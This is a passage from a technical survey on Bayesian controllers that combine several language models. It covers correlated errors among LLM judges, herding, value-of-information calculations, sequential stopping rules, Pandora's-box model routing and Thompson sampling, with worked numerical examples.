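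In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response of each pair is known to be better. The three frontier judges, each from a different company, were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the six-judge panel added three Gemini models.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
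|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Each was wrong on about 8 per cent of pairs, so when one was wrong, a second was wrong about 60 per cent of the time. The effective number of judges is a poor guide to a panel's accuracy. The panel of eleven has the highest effective number in the table, but its majority vote is less accurate than that of the three frontier models because it gives the small models' votes equal weight.

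A Bayesian controller would instead weight each message by its likelihood ratio. Suppose a frontier judge gives a verdict that has odds of 11.5 to 1 of being right. Agreement from a second frontier judge multiplies those odds by only about 1.6, given the measured correlation between the judges' errors. If their errors were independent, it would multiply them by 11.5. Agreement from a small model multiplies the odds by about 1.5, even though the small model is wrong a third of the time, because its errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of frontier models. Disagreement from a second frontier judge brings the odds back to even, while disagreement from a small model lowers them only to about 7 to 1.

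In one test, choosing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other method, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that asking one model repeatedly is worse, with an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model, against 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

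The highest error correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome increases every forecaster's error.

### Discounting the evidence

Tempering needs only one number per source, and it works without any account of why the sources agree. Statisticians call the resulting belief a power posterior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker gave such updates a general justification in 2016, by showing that a loss function can take the place of a likelihood. Their argument leaves open how large the exponent should be. (Whether a tempered controller still counts as Bayes-consistent is a question for a later section.)

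One natural choice of exponent is the effective number of judges divided by the actual number, which for Kohli's panel is 2.18/9, or 0.24. If the three labels are equally likely beforehand and judges who err are equally likely to choose either wrong label, this exponent reduces the confidence in a unanimous verdict from 99.98 per cent to about 82 per cent. The true figure was 91 per cent, so the exponent overcorrects. It gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 when the true odds were 10 to 1, but this is a much smaller error than the 5,000 to 1 obtained by assuming independence. It would be safer to choose the exponent by checking the controller's stated probabilities against outcomes on held-out tasks. Even then, the same exponent may not suit both unanimous and divided panels.

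Average correlation can also fail to reveal shared errors. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels in one dataset so that a group of judges biased by the order of the responses would be wrong together. As the share of altered labels rose to 20 per cent, the majority vote became less reliable, but the measured correlation between votes fell and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An exponent based on that number would have given the panel more weight as it became less reliable.

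A composite likelihood multiplies the likelihoods of small groups of messages, such as pairs, as if the groups were independent. The controller then has to learn only how each pair of models behaves, not how all of them behave together. In the five-message example there are ten pairs, and each message appears in four of them, so an exponent of 1/4 corrects for the repetition. If the messages are independent, each pair has a ratio of 16, and the result is the correct 1,024. If all five are copies, each pair has a ratio of only 4, and the result is 4 to the power 10/4, or 32. This gives a belief of 97 per cent, which is better than the 99.9 per cent from assuming independence but still far above the correct 80 per cent, because the pairwise likelihoods don't capture that the same message has appeared five times.

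In *Position*, Papamarkou and colleagues propose giving each agent its own exponent, based on its record. Whenever an outcome becomes known, the controller adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's fitted predictor gave to that outcome to the agent's total loss, *L*. The agent's weight is proportional to exp(−β*L*), where β controls how strongly past losses count. The controller rescales the weights to sum to one and multiplies them by a chosen maximum to get the exponents.

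This rule needs a steady supply of outcomes, and it measures the agents' accuracy but not their dependence on one another. Five equally accurate agents each get a weight of 1/5, whether they are independent or copies. With a maximum of 1, each exponent is 1/5, which is right for copies but discards evidence from independent agents. With a maximum of 5, each exponent is 1, which is right for independent agents but counts the same evidence five times if the agents are copies.

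The formula has two further problems. First, the loss is summed over the tasks on which the controller called that agent, so a rarely called agent looks reliable. An agent whose predictor is no better than a coin flip loses about 0.69 per call, or 6.9 after ten calls, while a good agent that loses 0.3 per call has a total loss of 30 after a hundred. With β set to 1, the first agent's weight is about ten billion times the second's. Using the average loss per call would fix this. Second, small differences in loss accumulate. If two agents have each answered 200 tasks and one loses 0.05 more per task, its weight is about 22,000 times smaller, even if its errors are independent of the other's and its evidence is useful. The exponential-weights method comes from a setting where the aim is to do almost as well as the best single adviser. That aim is closer to choosing a model for a task, which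 a later section covers.

### Modelling the shared errors

The controller can instead model the source of the shared errors. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest adding a hidden variable for the errors that an agent's repeated messages have in common, so that the messages are independent given this variable and the task's state. *CARE* (2026) applies the same idea to different judges, with hidden factors that affect several judges' scores.

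In the five-message example, suppose that with probability 0.1 all five messages are copies of one, and otherwise they are independent. Suppose also that each message is favourable for 80 per cent of correct programs and 20 per cent of incorrect ones, which gives the ratio of 4. The probability of five favourable messages is then

- for a correct program, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.375;
- for an incorrect one, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.020.

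A one-in-ten chance of copying reduces the likelihood ratio from 1,024 to about 18, and the resulting belief is 95 per cent.

Under this model, four favourable messages out of five are stronger evidence than five out of five, because a single dissent proves that the messages aren't copies. Four favourable messages and one unfavourable give a ratio of 4³, or 64, and a belief of 98.5 per cent. In Kohli's panel, by contrast, 91 per cent of verdicts were right when the judges were unanimous and 63 per cent when at least one dissented. Real models share some errors and not others, and a hidden variable of the wrong form can mislead a controller as badly as assuming independence.

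Another approach models the dependence between each pair of judges directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give each judge a parameter for its tendency to vote yes, and each pair a parameter for its tendency to vote yes together. Both can differ between the two hidden states. Six judges then need 21 parameters per state, compared with 6 under independence and 63 for a full table of joint votes. With six judges and between 1,000 and 3,000 items, this model was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumes independence:

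- 90 against 82 per cent on whether a passage answers a question;
- 79 against 72 per cent on toxic comments;
- 68 against 61 per cent on the correctness of summaries.

Other results are less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues screened 11 settings in fact-checking and code for cases where allowing for dependence would clearly help, and none met their criteria. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to dependence. But these studies mostly score the final verdict, while a controller also acts on how confident it is in that verdict. Discounting a unanimous vote lowers the controller's confidence without changing the verdict, and this can affect whether verification is worthwhile.

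Chen points out that pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three models' errors are fully independent, they are all wrong on an eighth of questions. But if the third model is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong on a quarter of questions. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, all three are never wrong together.

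Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2 per cent). A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3 per cent. Models that all fail may still give different wrong answers, which would at least warn a controller. On a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the answers were multiple-choice, but all of them failed on the same ten when they had to write their own answers. So a joint error rate measured on multiple-choice tests shouldn't be carried over to open-ended work.

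The remaining option is to count joint errors on labelled cases from the task itself. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels for their adaptive methods. A sample that size can reveal strong dependence but can't rule out rare joint failures. To justify the ratio of 1,024 from data alone, an engineer would have to show that all five messages are favourable for no more than about 0.03 per cent of incorrect programs. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 9,000 incorrect programs, even if none of them received five favourable messages. A controller that reaches 99.9 per cent by multiplying the ratios for each message therefore gets most of that confidence from assuming independence.

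Unlabelled data can reveal some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Using the models' written verdicts on three datasets, the method could certify that at least 2 to 11 per cent of jointly accepted claims were false, while the true share was 8 to 37 per cent. It missed cases where at least one model gave consistent but wrong answers, because without labels these look the same as correct ones. A low certified share therefore doesn't show that shared errors are rare.

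### When agents see each other's answers

So far, each model has answered without seeing the others' answers. If agents work in sequence and read earlier answers, their answers become dependent even when their observations were independent. Jain and Krishnamurthy study this with social learning, a model from economics. Each agent makes a private observation, combines it with a public belief by Bayes' rule, and announces the answer with the lowest expected loss. Later agents see the announcement but not the observation behind it.

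Suppose the public belief starts at 50 per cent, each observation is right 80 per cent of the time, and an agent with even odds announces what it observed. The first two agents both announce their own observations. If both announce "correct", the public odds become 16 to 1. A third agent that observes signs of a bug divides these odds by 4, which leaves 4 to 1, so it announces "correct" anyway. It would have made the same announcement whatever it observed, so the announcement carries no information and the public belief doesn't change. The fourth agent and every agent after it are then in the same position as the third, a situation called herding.

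If the first two agents disagree, their announcements cancel and the next two start afresh. The herd ends up wrong with probability 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 5.9 per cent, however many agents join it. A majority vote of 15 private observations would be wrong only 0.4 per cent of the time. A controller that counted ten agreeing announcements as independent would put the odds that they are right at about a million to one, when the odds are really 16 to 1.

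Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that under their assumptions a herd forms in finite time with probability 1. Letting each agent also see the observations of a fixed number of its predecessors delays the herd but doesn't prevent it. They demonstrate herding with agents that decide whether a user spreads hate speech, using the language model Mixtral to read the user's posts. In one of the two runs they show, the agents settled on the wrong answer. Mixtral only supplied the observations, and a separate Bayesian calculation determined the announcements. The demonstration therefore doesn't measure how readily language models defer to each other when they read each other's answers directly.

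The controller can also count the same evidence twice if a model repeats the controller's own belief back to it. Suppose a critic's favourable message raises the controller's belief from 50 to 80 per cent, and the controller includes that figure in its prompt to a reviewer. The reviewer finds nothing to add and replies "80 per cent". If the controller treats this reply as a new message with a likelihood ratio of 4, its belief rises to 94 per cent, even though only the critic supplied any evidence.

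A controller can avoid both problems by querying agents separately, keeping its current belief out of their prompts, and recording what each agent observed as well as its verdict. This isn't always possible, since a reviewer may need to respond to an earlier review. In that case, Papamarkou and colleagues suggest making the observation model depend on the history of the interaction. The engineer then has to estimate how often the reviewer approves correct and incorrect programs after a favourable review, and separately after an unfavourable one. This requires labelled cases of correct and incorrect programs for both kinds of earlier review.

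## Deciding whether another call is worth its price

A message is worth paying for only if it might change what the controller does. In the first section's example, the controller would have given up at a belief of 0.7, but a pass on the public tests made the verifier worth calling. That possibility made the tests worth about 3.6 units, and they cost 2.

To define this value in general, let *b*(*s*) be the controller's probability for state *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) the utility of final action *a* in that state. If the controller makes no more calls, the best it can do is

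*V*₀(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*), summing over *s*

If it could learn the state first, it would choose the best action for each state. The value of perfect information is the resulting improvement:

VPI = Σ *b*(*s*) max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *s*) − *V*₀(*b*)

A real check returns a message *o* that only moves the belief, from *b* to *b*ₒ. The value of this imperfect information is

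VOI = Σ P(*o*) *V*₀(*b*ₒ) − *V*₀(*b*), summing over *o*

Neither quantity can be negative. Let *a*\* be the best action before the message. The controller could ignore the message and take *a*\*, which would earn *V*₀(*b*) on average because the posteriors average out to the prior. Choosing the best action after each message does at least as well. The value is zero when *a*\* remains a best action whatever the message is.

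The proof leaves out the price of the call and the computation needed to work out what the message implies. It also calculates the averages using the controller's own observation model, so a message can do harm if that model is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose that a verified correct program is worth 100, verification costs 40, and the controller believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the program is correct. Verifying now yields 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 on average, which is better than giving up, which yields 0. With perfect information, the controller would verify only correct programs and earn 0.5 × (100 − 40) = 30 on average. The value of perfect information is therefore 30 − 10 = 20, and no check on this program can be worth more.

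Suppose a critic has a price of 2 and passes 95 per cent of correct programs and 20 per cent of wrong ones. This program has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, so the critic passes it with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575. A pass raises the belief that the program is correct to 0.475 / 0.575, or 82.6 per cent, and verifying is then worth 42.6. A failure lowers the belief to 5.9 per cent, and the controller gives up and earns nothing. Before the critic's price, the controller therefore expects to earn 0.575 × 42.6 = 24.5 with the critic, compared with 10 without it, so the critic is worth 14.5. The controller should buy the check, because it still expects to earn 22.5 after paying for it.

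Suppose the critic passes the program and the controller can buy a second critic of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's. A second pass would raise the belief to 95.8 per cent. A failure would lower it to 22.9 per cent, below the 40 per cent at which verification breaks even, so the controller would skip a verification that loses money on average. The chance of avoiding that loss is worth about 3.1, so the second critic is also worth buying.

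| Results so far | Belief | Value of acting now | Value of one more independent critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 | 14.5 |
| One pass | 82.6% | 42.6 | 3.1 |
| Two passes | 95.8% | 55.8 | 0 |
| One failure | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Once two critics have passed the program, calling a third has no value, even if it is just as accurate and independent. If the third critic failed the program, the belief that the program is correct would fall only to 58.5 per cent, and the controller would still verify.

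A copy of the first critic is worth nothing at any stage, because its answer is already known. Suppose instead that the second critic repeats the first one's verdict some fraction of the time and otherwise judges independently. Its value falls in proportion to that fraction, and it is no longer worth 2 units once the fraction exceeds about 35 per cent. A controller that assumes the critics are independent would keep calling the second one even then.

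The value of this critic peaks at 18 when the starting belief is 40 per cent, where verifying and giving up have equal expected value, and falls on both sides. If the controller looks one call ahead, the critic is worth its price for beliefs between about 15 and 86 per cent.

A bad observation model can make the value of a call negative. Suppose the critic is really a coin flip, but the controller assumes it has rates of 95 and 20 per cent. The controller discards half the programs at random and verifies the rest, earning 5 on average, or 3 after subtracting 2 for the critic call. Verifying every program without calling the critic would have earned 10 on average.

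The same calculation applies to questions for a human. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent calculates the value of deciding after hearing the answer to each question it could ask the user. It subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for interrupting the user, then asks the question with the largest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of this kind all predict that the timing of a question matters. Learning which date format the user wants is more useful before the agent has written the program than after.

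### Planning several calls ahead

Judging each call by its immediate effect on the decision can go wrong, because a call may be useful mainly for what it makes possible next. Suppose a program has only a 15 per cent chance of being correct. Calling a critic is then worth 1.75, which is less than its price, so a controller that looks only one call ahead gives up. But if the critic passes the program, that chance rises to 45.6 per cent, and a second critic becomes very useful. Buying the first critic, then the second if the first passes the program, earns 4.1 on average after all costs.

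In a more extreme case, two observations are useful only in combination. Suppose that one module of a program writes times in either local or universal time, and another module reads them as one or the other. The four combinations are equally likely, and the program works only if the modules match. Inspecting one module leaves the probability that the program works at 50 per cent, whatever the inspection reveals, so its one-step value is zero. Inspecting both shows whether the program works. If each inspection costs 2 units and verification costs the same as before, inspecting both has an expected value of 30 − 4 = 26. A controller that looks only one call ahead inspects neither module and verifies at once, for an expected value of 10.

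The remedy is to count the value of later choices when evaluating the current one. If *n* calls remain, the value of a belief satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*V*ₙ(*b*) = max { *V*₀(*b*), max over *k* of [ −*c*ₖ + Σ P(*o* | *b*, *k*) *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*ₖₒ) ] }

*c*ₖ is the price of call *k*, *b*ₖₒ is the belief after that call returns message *o*, and the sum runs over messages. The first term is the value of deciding now, and the second is the value of making the best call and then continuing optimally. If a call may also alter the program, *b*ₖₒ must account for that change, as in the POMDP update.

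The controller solves the equation backwards. It first finds *V*₀, the value of each belief when no calls remain, then uses it to find *V*₁, and so on. In the worked example with two independent critics, this gives a plan worth 23.1: buy the first critic, buy the second after a pass, and verify only if both pass the program. (As before, the controller also has to remember which critics it has used.)

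With many tools and long tasks, an exact solution soon takes too much computation, so practical controllers often look only one or two calls ahead. Amin's hiring controller uses an even simpler shortcut, which is tested alongside the coding controllers in a later section. Two special cases, however, have exact solutions that are simple enough to use.

### Wald's test and repeated sampling

Wald's sequential test assumes that the controller can buy as many observations as it likes at a fixed price each, and that the observations are independent given the state. After each observation, the controller faces the same problem with an updated belief, so the best policy depends only on that belief and not on the number of observations so far.

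Two thresholds are enough to describe that policy. Near certainty, even perfect information is worth less than the price of an observation, so the controller stops. If stopping with a given decision is best at two different beliefs, it is also best at every belief between them. Suppose the controller holds an intermediate belief and learns which of the two beliefs is right before acting. It would stop with the same decision either way, and since this knowledge can't hurt, the controller can't do better by sampling further without it. The controller therefore continues only when its belief lies within a single interval, or never if observations cost too much.

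*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions with two possible answers. The controller stops when its probability of being wrong is at most α. If the prior odds are even and α is 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio has to reach 19 in favour of either answer. In the worked example, each pass from the critic has a ratio of 4.75, so two passes give 22.6 and the controller stops. A single failure has a ratio of 1/16, which is just short of the 1/19 needed to stop.

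When several models are available, the controller must also choose which one to call. Li and colleagues measure each model by its average log-likelihood ratio per call in favour of the truth, which can depend on what the truth is. The critic from the worked example averages about 1.3 units per call when the program is correct and 1.9 when it is wrong. A stricter critic, which passes 80 per cent of correct programs and 5 per cent of wrong ones, averages about 1.9 units when the program is correct and 1.3 when it is wrong. If the two cost the same, their method would call the stricter critic while the program looks correct and the original one while it looks wrong.

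They prove that, as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the cost of such a two-model policy approaches the lowest possible cost, however many models are available. An exactly optimal policy may still need all of them. In their example, each model is the best choice at a different belief, because a negative answer from it is just strong enough to end the test from that point. Relying on one model can cost arbitrarily more than using two. When each answer carries little evidence, fixing the number of calls in advance costs four times as much as deciding after each answer whether to make another call.

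These results assume that every call provides independent evidence, even when the controller asks the same model the same question again. But Chen found that one model's repeated samples tend to share errors, so repetition can't reduce the controller's true error rate to an arbitrarily low level. The two-model result is more plausible when each call tests something new, such as a different random input to the program.

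Repeated sampling is better justified when the aim is to find a model's most frequent answer. Self-consistency, a common method for mathematics problems, samples a fixed number of solutions, often 40 or 64, and takes the most frequent final answer. Many questions need fewer samples. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Wald's sequential test to stop sampling once one answer is clearly ahead of the runner-up. On 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort scored 90 per cent with either method, but the sequential test used 85 per cent fewer tokens than 40 samples. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, it used 86 per cent fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 68.2 to 66.7 per cent.

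These savings come partly from loosening the test. Lee and colleagues accept weak evidence that no answer dominates, reasoning that the leading answer is often wrong in such cases anyway. They set the permitted rates of missing a dominant answer and of falsely declaring one so that the two add up to nearly 1. Under Wald's usual formulas, this puts both stopping thresholds near a likelihood ratio of 1. The rule seems to work on these benchmarks, but it gives little of the protection against error that Wald's test normally provides.

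Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, add a prior for how concentrated a model's answers tend to be, learned from earlier questions. With two possible answers, where the model gives the more common one with probability *p*, the controller stops when the lead reaches

log((1 − δ) / δ) / log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rounded up

where δ is the permitted chance of picking the less common answer. For δ = 0.05, a lead of four is needed if *p* is 0.7, but only two if *p* is 0.9. With more possible answers the exact posterior takes too long to compute. Huang and colleagues prove that tracking the counts of the top two answers, and pooling the rest, loses nothing in the limit of high confidence.

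Both methods identify the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong. Their hidden state describes the model, so a posterior of 95 per cent doesn't mean that the answer has a 95 per cent chance of being correct. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses confidence scores to form a posterior over the candidate answers. Across five reasoning benchmarks, this cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of self-consistency. It can in principle select a correct answer that appears rarely, but only if the confidence scores help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

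### Pandora's box

The second solved case is a search for the best of several options. Pandora has a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. She knows the probability distribution of each prize's value, pays to open each box, and may keep only one prize. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979.

For each box, Weitzman's rule calculates a reservation value *s*, the prize already in hand that would make Pandora indifferent to opening the box. It solves

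*c* = E[max(*X* − *s*, 0)]

where *c* is the price of opening the box and *X* is the unknown prize. If *X* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the right side is (1 − *s*)² / 2. With a price of 0.02, *s* is therefore 0.8. Pandora opens the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when her best prize is at least as good as the highest reservation value among the closed boxes. Each reservation value depends on its own box alone, so she never has to plan over combinations of boxes.

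Pandora may do better to open a box with a lower average prize first, as the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains. Suppose that a second box also costs 0.02 to open, and contains 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Its average prize is 0.2, against 0.5 for the first box, but its reservation value is higher, at 0.9. Opening this riskier box first earns 0.564 on average, slightly more than the 0.561 from the reverse order, because Pandora can stop at once if it contains 1 and can still open the other box if it doesn't.

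The rule is even simpler when every box is the same, as when a system samples one language model repeatedly and scores each response. The system then takes the first response that scores at least *s*. In the uniform example, this needs five samples on average and earns 0.8 after costs. The best fixed plan, drawing six samples and keeping the highest-scoring one, earns 0.737.

A real system doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it from the responses so far and stop when the best response beats an optimistic estimate of the reservation value. Using an optimistic estimate makes the method less likely to stop too early after a few unlucky samples. They tested it on 200 prompts with four small open models and two reward models (models trained to score responses). The method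 needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations to match the quality of a fixed number of samples, with the largest reductions at the highest quality targets. They measured quality by the reward model's score, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the results.

With several different models, each call opens a different box. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, consider a company that queries models in turn for each request, for example to write an advertisement, and uses one of the outputs. The company learns only how well the output it used performed. Their method learns the reservation values directly from experience, without modelling everything each model might write. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method's total shortfall from Weitzman's policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests,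 so the shortfall per request shrinks towards zero.

In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) instead treat opening a box as paying for a better estimate of how well a model would do on a task. Their router can do this for each model before choosing one. For mathematics problems, it has the model generate the first 20 tokens of its reasoning, and a second model predicts from these whether the attempt will succeed. The router may also choose a model without this estimate, which Weitzman's rule doesn't allow. Finding the best policy is then computationally hard in general, so they use an approximation that holds one unopened box in reserve. They also recalculate the remaining reservation values after each estimate, because a problem that is hard for one model is often hard for others.

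The table gives each method's average loss, which is the shortfall from the best model in hindsight plus the price of the estimates. A lower loss is better. Fisch and colleagues averaged the loss over a range of prices.

| Task | Cheap estimates only | All expensive estimates | Expensive estimates for close contenders | Pandora's Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2 models | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
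| Questions with document retrieval, 3 models | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.118 |
| General benchmarks, over 100 models | 0.393 | 2.356 | 0.389 | 0.386 |

The router did best or tied for best on every task, but a simple rule that investigates only the close contenders did nearly as well. The rule didn't have to determine how much to investigate, because its total number of expensive estimates was set to match the router's. Much of the router's benefit therefore seems to come from determining how much to investigate, with a smaller gain from choosing where.

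Fisch and colleagues also let a model's operator decide whether to pay for an estimate before accepting a task at a posted price. The value of information depends on whose utility is used to calculate it. When the price came from noisy estimates of the competing models, calculating the value of information raised the operator's own profit but could send tasks to less capable models.

Weitzman's rule assumes that the options are independent, so it fits a choice among separate programs better than a choice among critics of the same program. Those critics all give evidence about the same hidden state, so one critic's output changes what to expect from the others.

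### Information that changes no decision

Expected information gain is a common alternative to the value of information. It measures how much a message should reduce uncertainty about an unknown θ, using entropy, *H*, which is zero when the answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely:

EIG = *H*(θ) − E[*H*(θ | *o*)]

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to choose questions in the guessing game 20 Questions. At each turn, a language model lists possible answers that fit the replies so far and proposes several questions. The system estimates each question's information gain from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under every listed answer, then asks the question with the highest estimate.

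The estimate uses an equivalent formula: the uncertainty about the reply, minus the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. In the paper's example, the reply to whether a mystery celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 would remain even if θ, the celebrity's name, were known. Asking that question therefore gains only 0.01 bits, whereas asking whether the person is European gains 0.80.

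With GPT-4o guessing celebrities, the method succeeded in 86 per cent of games, compared with 45 per cent when the model made up its own questions. When the model had the same candidate questions and picked the most informative itself, it succeeded in only 50 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from the explicit calculation, at least with models of that generation. Across all the models and categories in the game, the method beat plain prompting by an average of 37 percentage points.

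In 20 Questions, each question uses one turn and the only goal is to identify θ, so reducing uncertainty is a reasonable aim. In other problems, that aim can lead a controller to gather facts that change no decision. Suppose an outage has eight equally likely causes. Undoing the latest release fixes seven of them, and calling an outside supplier fixes only the eighth. Either action is worth 100 if it works and nothing otherwise, so undoing the release is worth 87.5 on average. One diagnostic divides the causes into two groups of four, and another detects only the eighth cause.

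The first diagnostic provides one bit of information, but undoing the release remains the best choice whichever group it indicates, so its value is zero. The second provides only 0.54 bits, but the controller can use the result to decide when to call the supplier, so its value is 12.5. A controller that maximized expected information gain would therefore choose the wrong diagnostic.

If θ is redefined as whether undoing the release would work, the second diagnostic scores higher than the first, at 0.54 bits to 0.14. But the first still has a positive score even though it has no value. Similarly, the third critic in the worked example would provide about 0.10 bits of information about whether the program is correct, yet it isn't worth calling even at a small price. Information gain alone doesn't determine when to stop making calls, and setting a minimum number of bits doesn't solve the problem,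 because the worth of a bit depends on the decision.

### Separating the signals from the decision rule

All these calculations need a controller that keeps its beliefs separate from its decision rule. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) argues for this separation on broader grounds. Many systems ask a language model to assess the situation and choose an action in a single call, so when they fail, it is hard to tell whether the assessment or the choice was wrong. In Sun's design, one component estimates signals, such as the probability that the available information is sufficient, and an explicit rule uses them to choose an action. The signals may be Bayesian posteriors, but they can also be similarity scores or simple checks for missing fields.

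In the first experiment, a small language model had to schedule meetings when some details were missing. The separate controller checked whether all four required fields were present and asked a question if any were missing. The system with this controller succeeded in every run. When a single prompt left the model to decide whether to ask or proceed, success fell from 100 per cent with at most one field missing to 10 per cent with all four missing.

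The separation also helped locate a fault. When Sun repeated the experiment with Llama 3, the controller succeeded in only 75 per cent of the runs with one missing field. The logs showed that the controller had correctly identified the missing field and decided to ask, but the component that wrote the question had asked about something else. Restricting questions to the missing fields raised success to 100 per cent without changing the decision rule.

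The second experiment was to find a person in a database from a partial description. In the hardest version, the separate controller always succeeded, while prompting succeeded 35 per cent of the time, even when the prompt spelled out the decision rule. However, the controller had updated its list of candidates after a failed guess, and the prompted model didn't have the updated list. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping an explicit record of the belief than for using a particular decision rule.

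In the third experiment, the system had to decide whether it could answer a question from the passages it had retrieved or needed to retrieve more. For the 50 questions whose answers appeared only after further retrieval, Sun's results table gives a success rate of 14 per cent for a single prompt and 88 per cent for a separate controller using the same model. (The paper's text gives 12 and 86.) In 64 per cent of the prompt's failures on these questions, the model wrote that the answer was missing but still chose to stop. Replacing the model's estimate with one that also used text similarity raised success to 94 per cent with the same decision rule.

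However, this experiment counted any question as a success if the answer was somewhere in the final set of passages, and it did not penalize retrieval. A controller that always retrieved as much as possible would have scored 100 per cent on those 50 questions by construction. Over all 150 questions, it would have succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than the separate controller, which averaged 1.2 rounds of retrieval out of a maximum of 2. Stopping early was therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for each round was more than about 5 per cent of the value of a successful answer.

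Sun's rule also tests only whether the current passages seem sufficient, not whether more retrieval would help. On the 50 questions whose source passage could not be retrieved, the separate controller averaged 1.66 rounds of retrieval and succeeded 18 per cent of the time, while the single prompt averaged 0.14 rounds and succeeded 14 per cent of the time. To avoid most of those wasted rounds, a controller would need to estimate how likely the next batch of passages is to contain the answer.

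## Learning which model to send a task to

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that each critic's error rates and each model's success rate were known. A controller that routes tasks among several models often has to learn those rates as it works, so it needs beliefs about the models as well as about the current task.

Once the verifier has checked a program, the controller has no further use for its belief about that program. Its belief about how often a model writes correct programs matters for every later task, so the controller carries it forward and refines it with each result. (The reliability weights in an earlier section also come from past results, but they adjust how far a message moves the belief about a single task.)

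Suppose one model has solved 7 of 10 tasks and another has solved 700 of 1,000. Each has about a 70 per cent chance of solving the next one, so a controller with only one task left should treat them alike. With many tasks left, the controller should try the first model more, because that model's true success rate could plausibly be 50 or 85 per cent, and knowing it more precisely would help the controller assign later tasks. Further trials of the second model would reveal little.

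In *Position*, Papamarkou and colleagues give each model *i* unknown parameters ψᵢ, which determine how likely it is to succeed on a task with observable features *x*, such as its subject or length. The posterior over all the models' parameters is

P(ψ | history) ∝ P(ψ) × Π P(*y*ₛ | *x*ₛ, *i*ₛ, ψ), multiplying over past tasks *s*

where *i*ₛ is the model that handled task *s* and *y*ₛ is the result. Averaging over this posterior gives πᵢ(*x*), the predicted chance that model *i* will succeed on a new task. If a success is worth *u* and the model costs *c*ᵢ, the best choice for that task alone has the highest value of *u* πᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢ.

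### Thompson sampling with two models

A controller that always makes the best choice for the current task may never learn that a model it rarely uses is better. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple remedy. The controller draws one plausible success rate for each model from its posterior, then chooses as if those rates were true. A model with an uncertain rate sometimes gets a high draw, so the controller tries it.

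If each model has a single unknown success rate, the belief about that rate is usually a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). Under Beta(1, 1), every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each success adds one to α, each failure adds one to β, and the mean of the distribution is α / (α + β). If the initial belief is Beta(1, 1), this mean is the same smoothed rate that the coding controller calculated for its critics.

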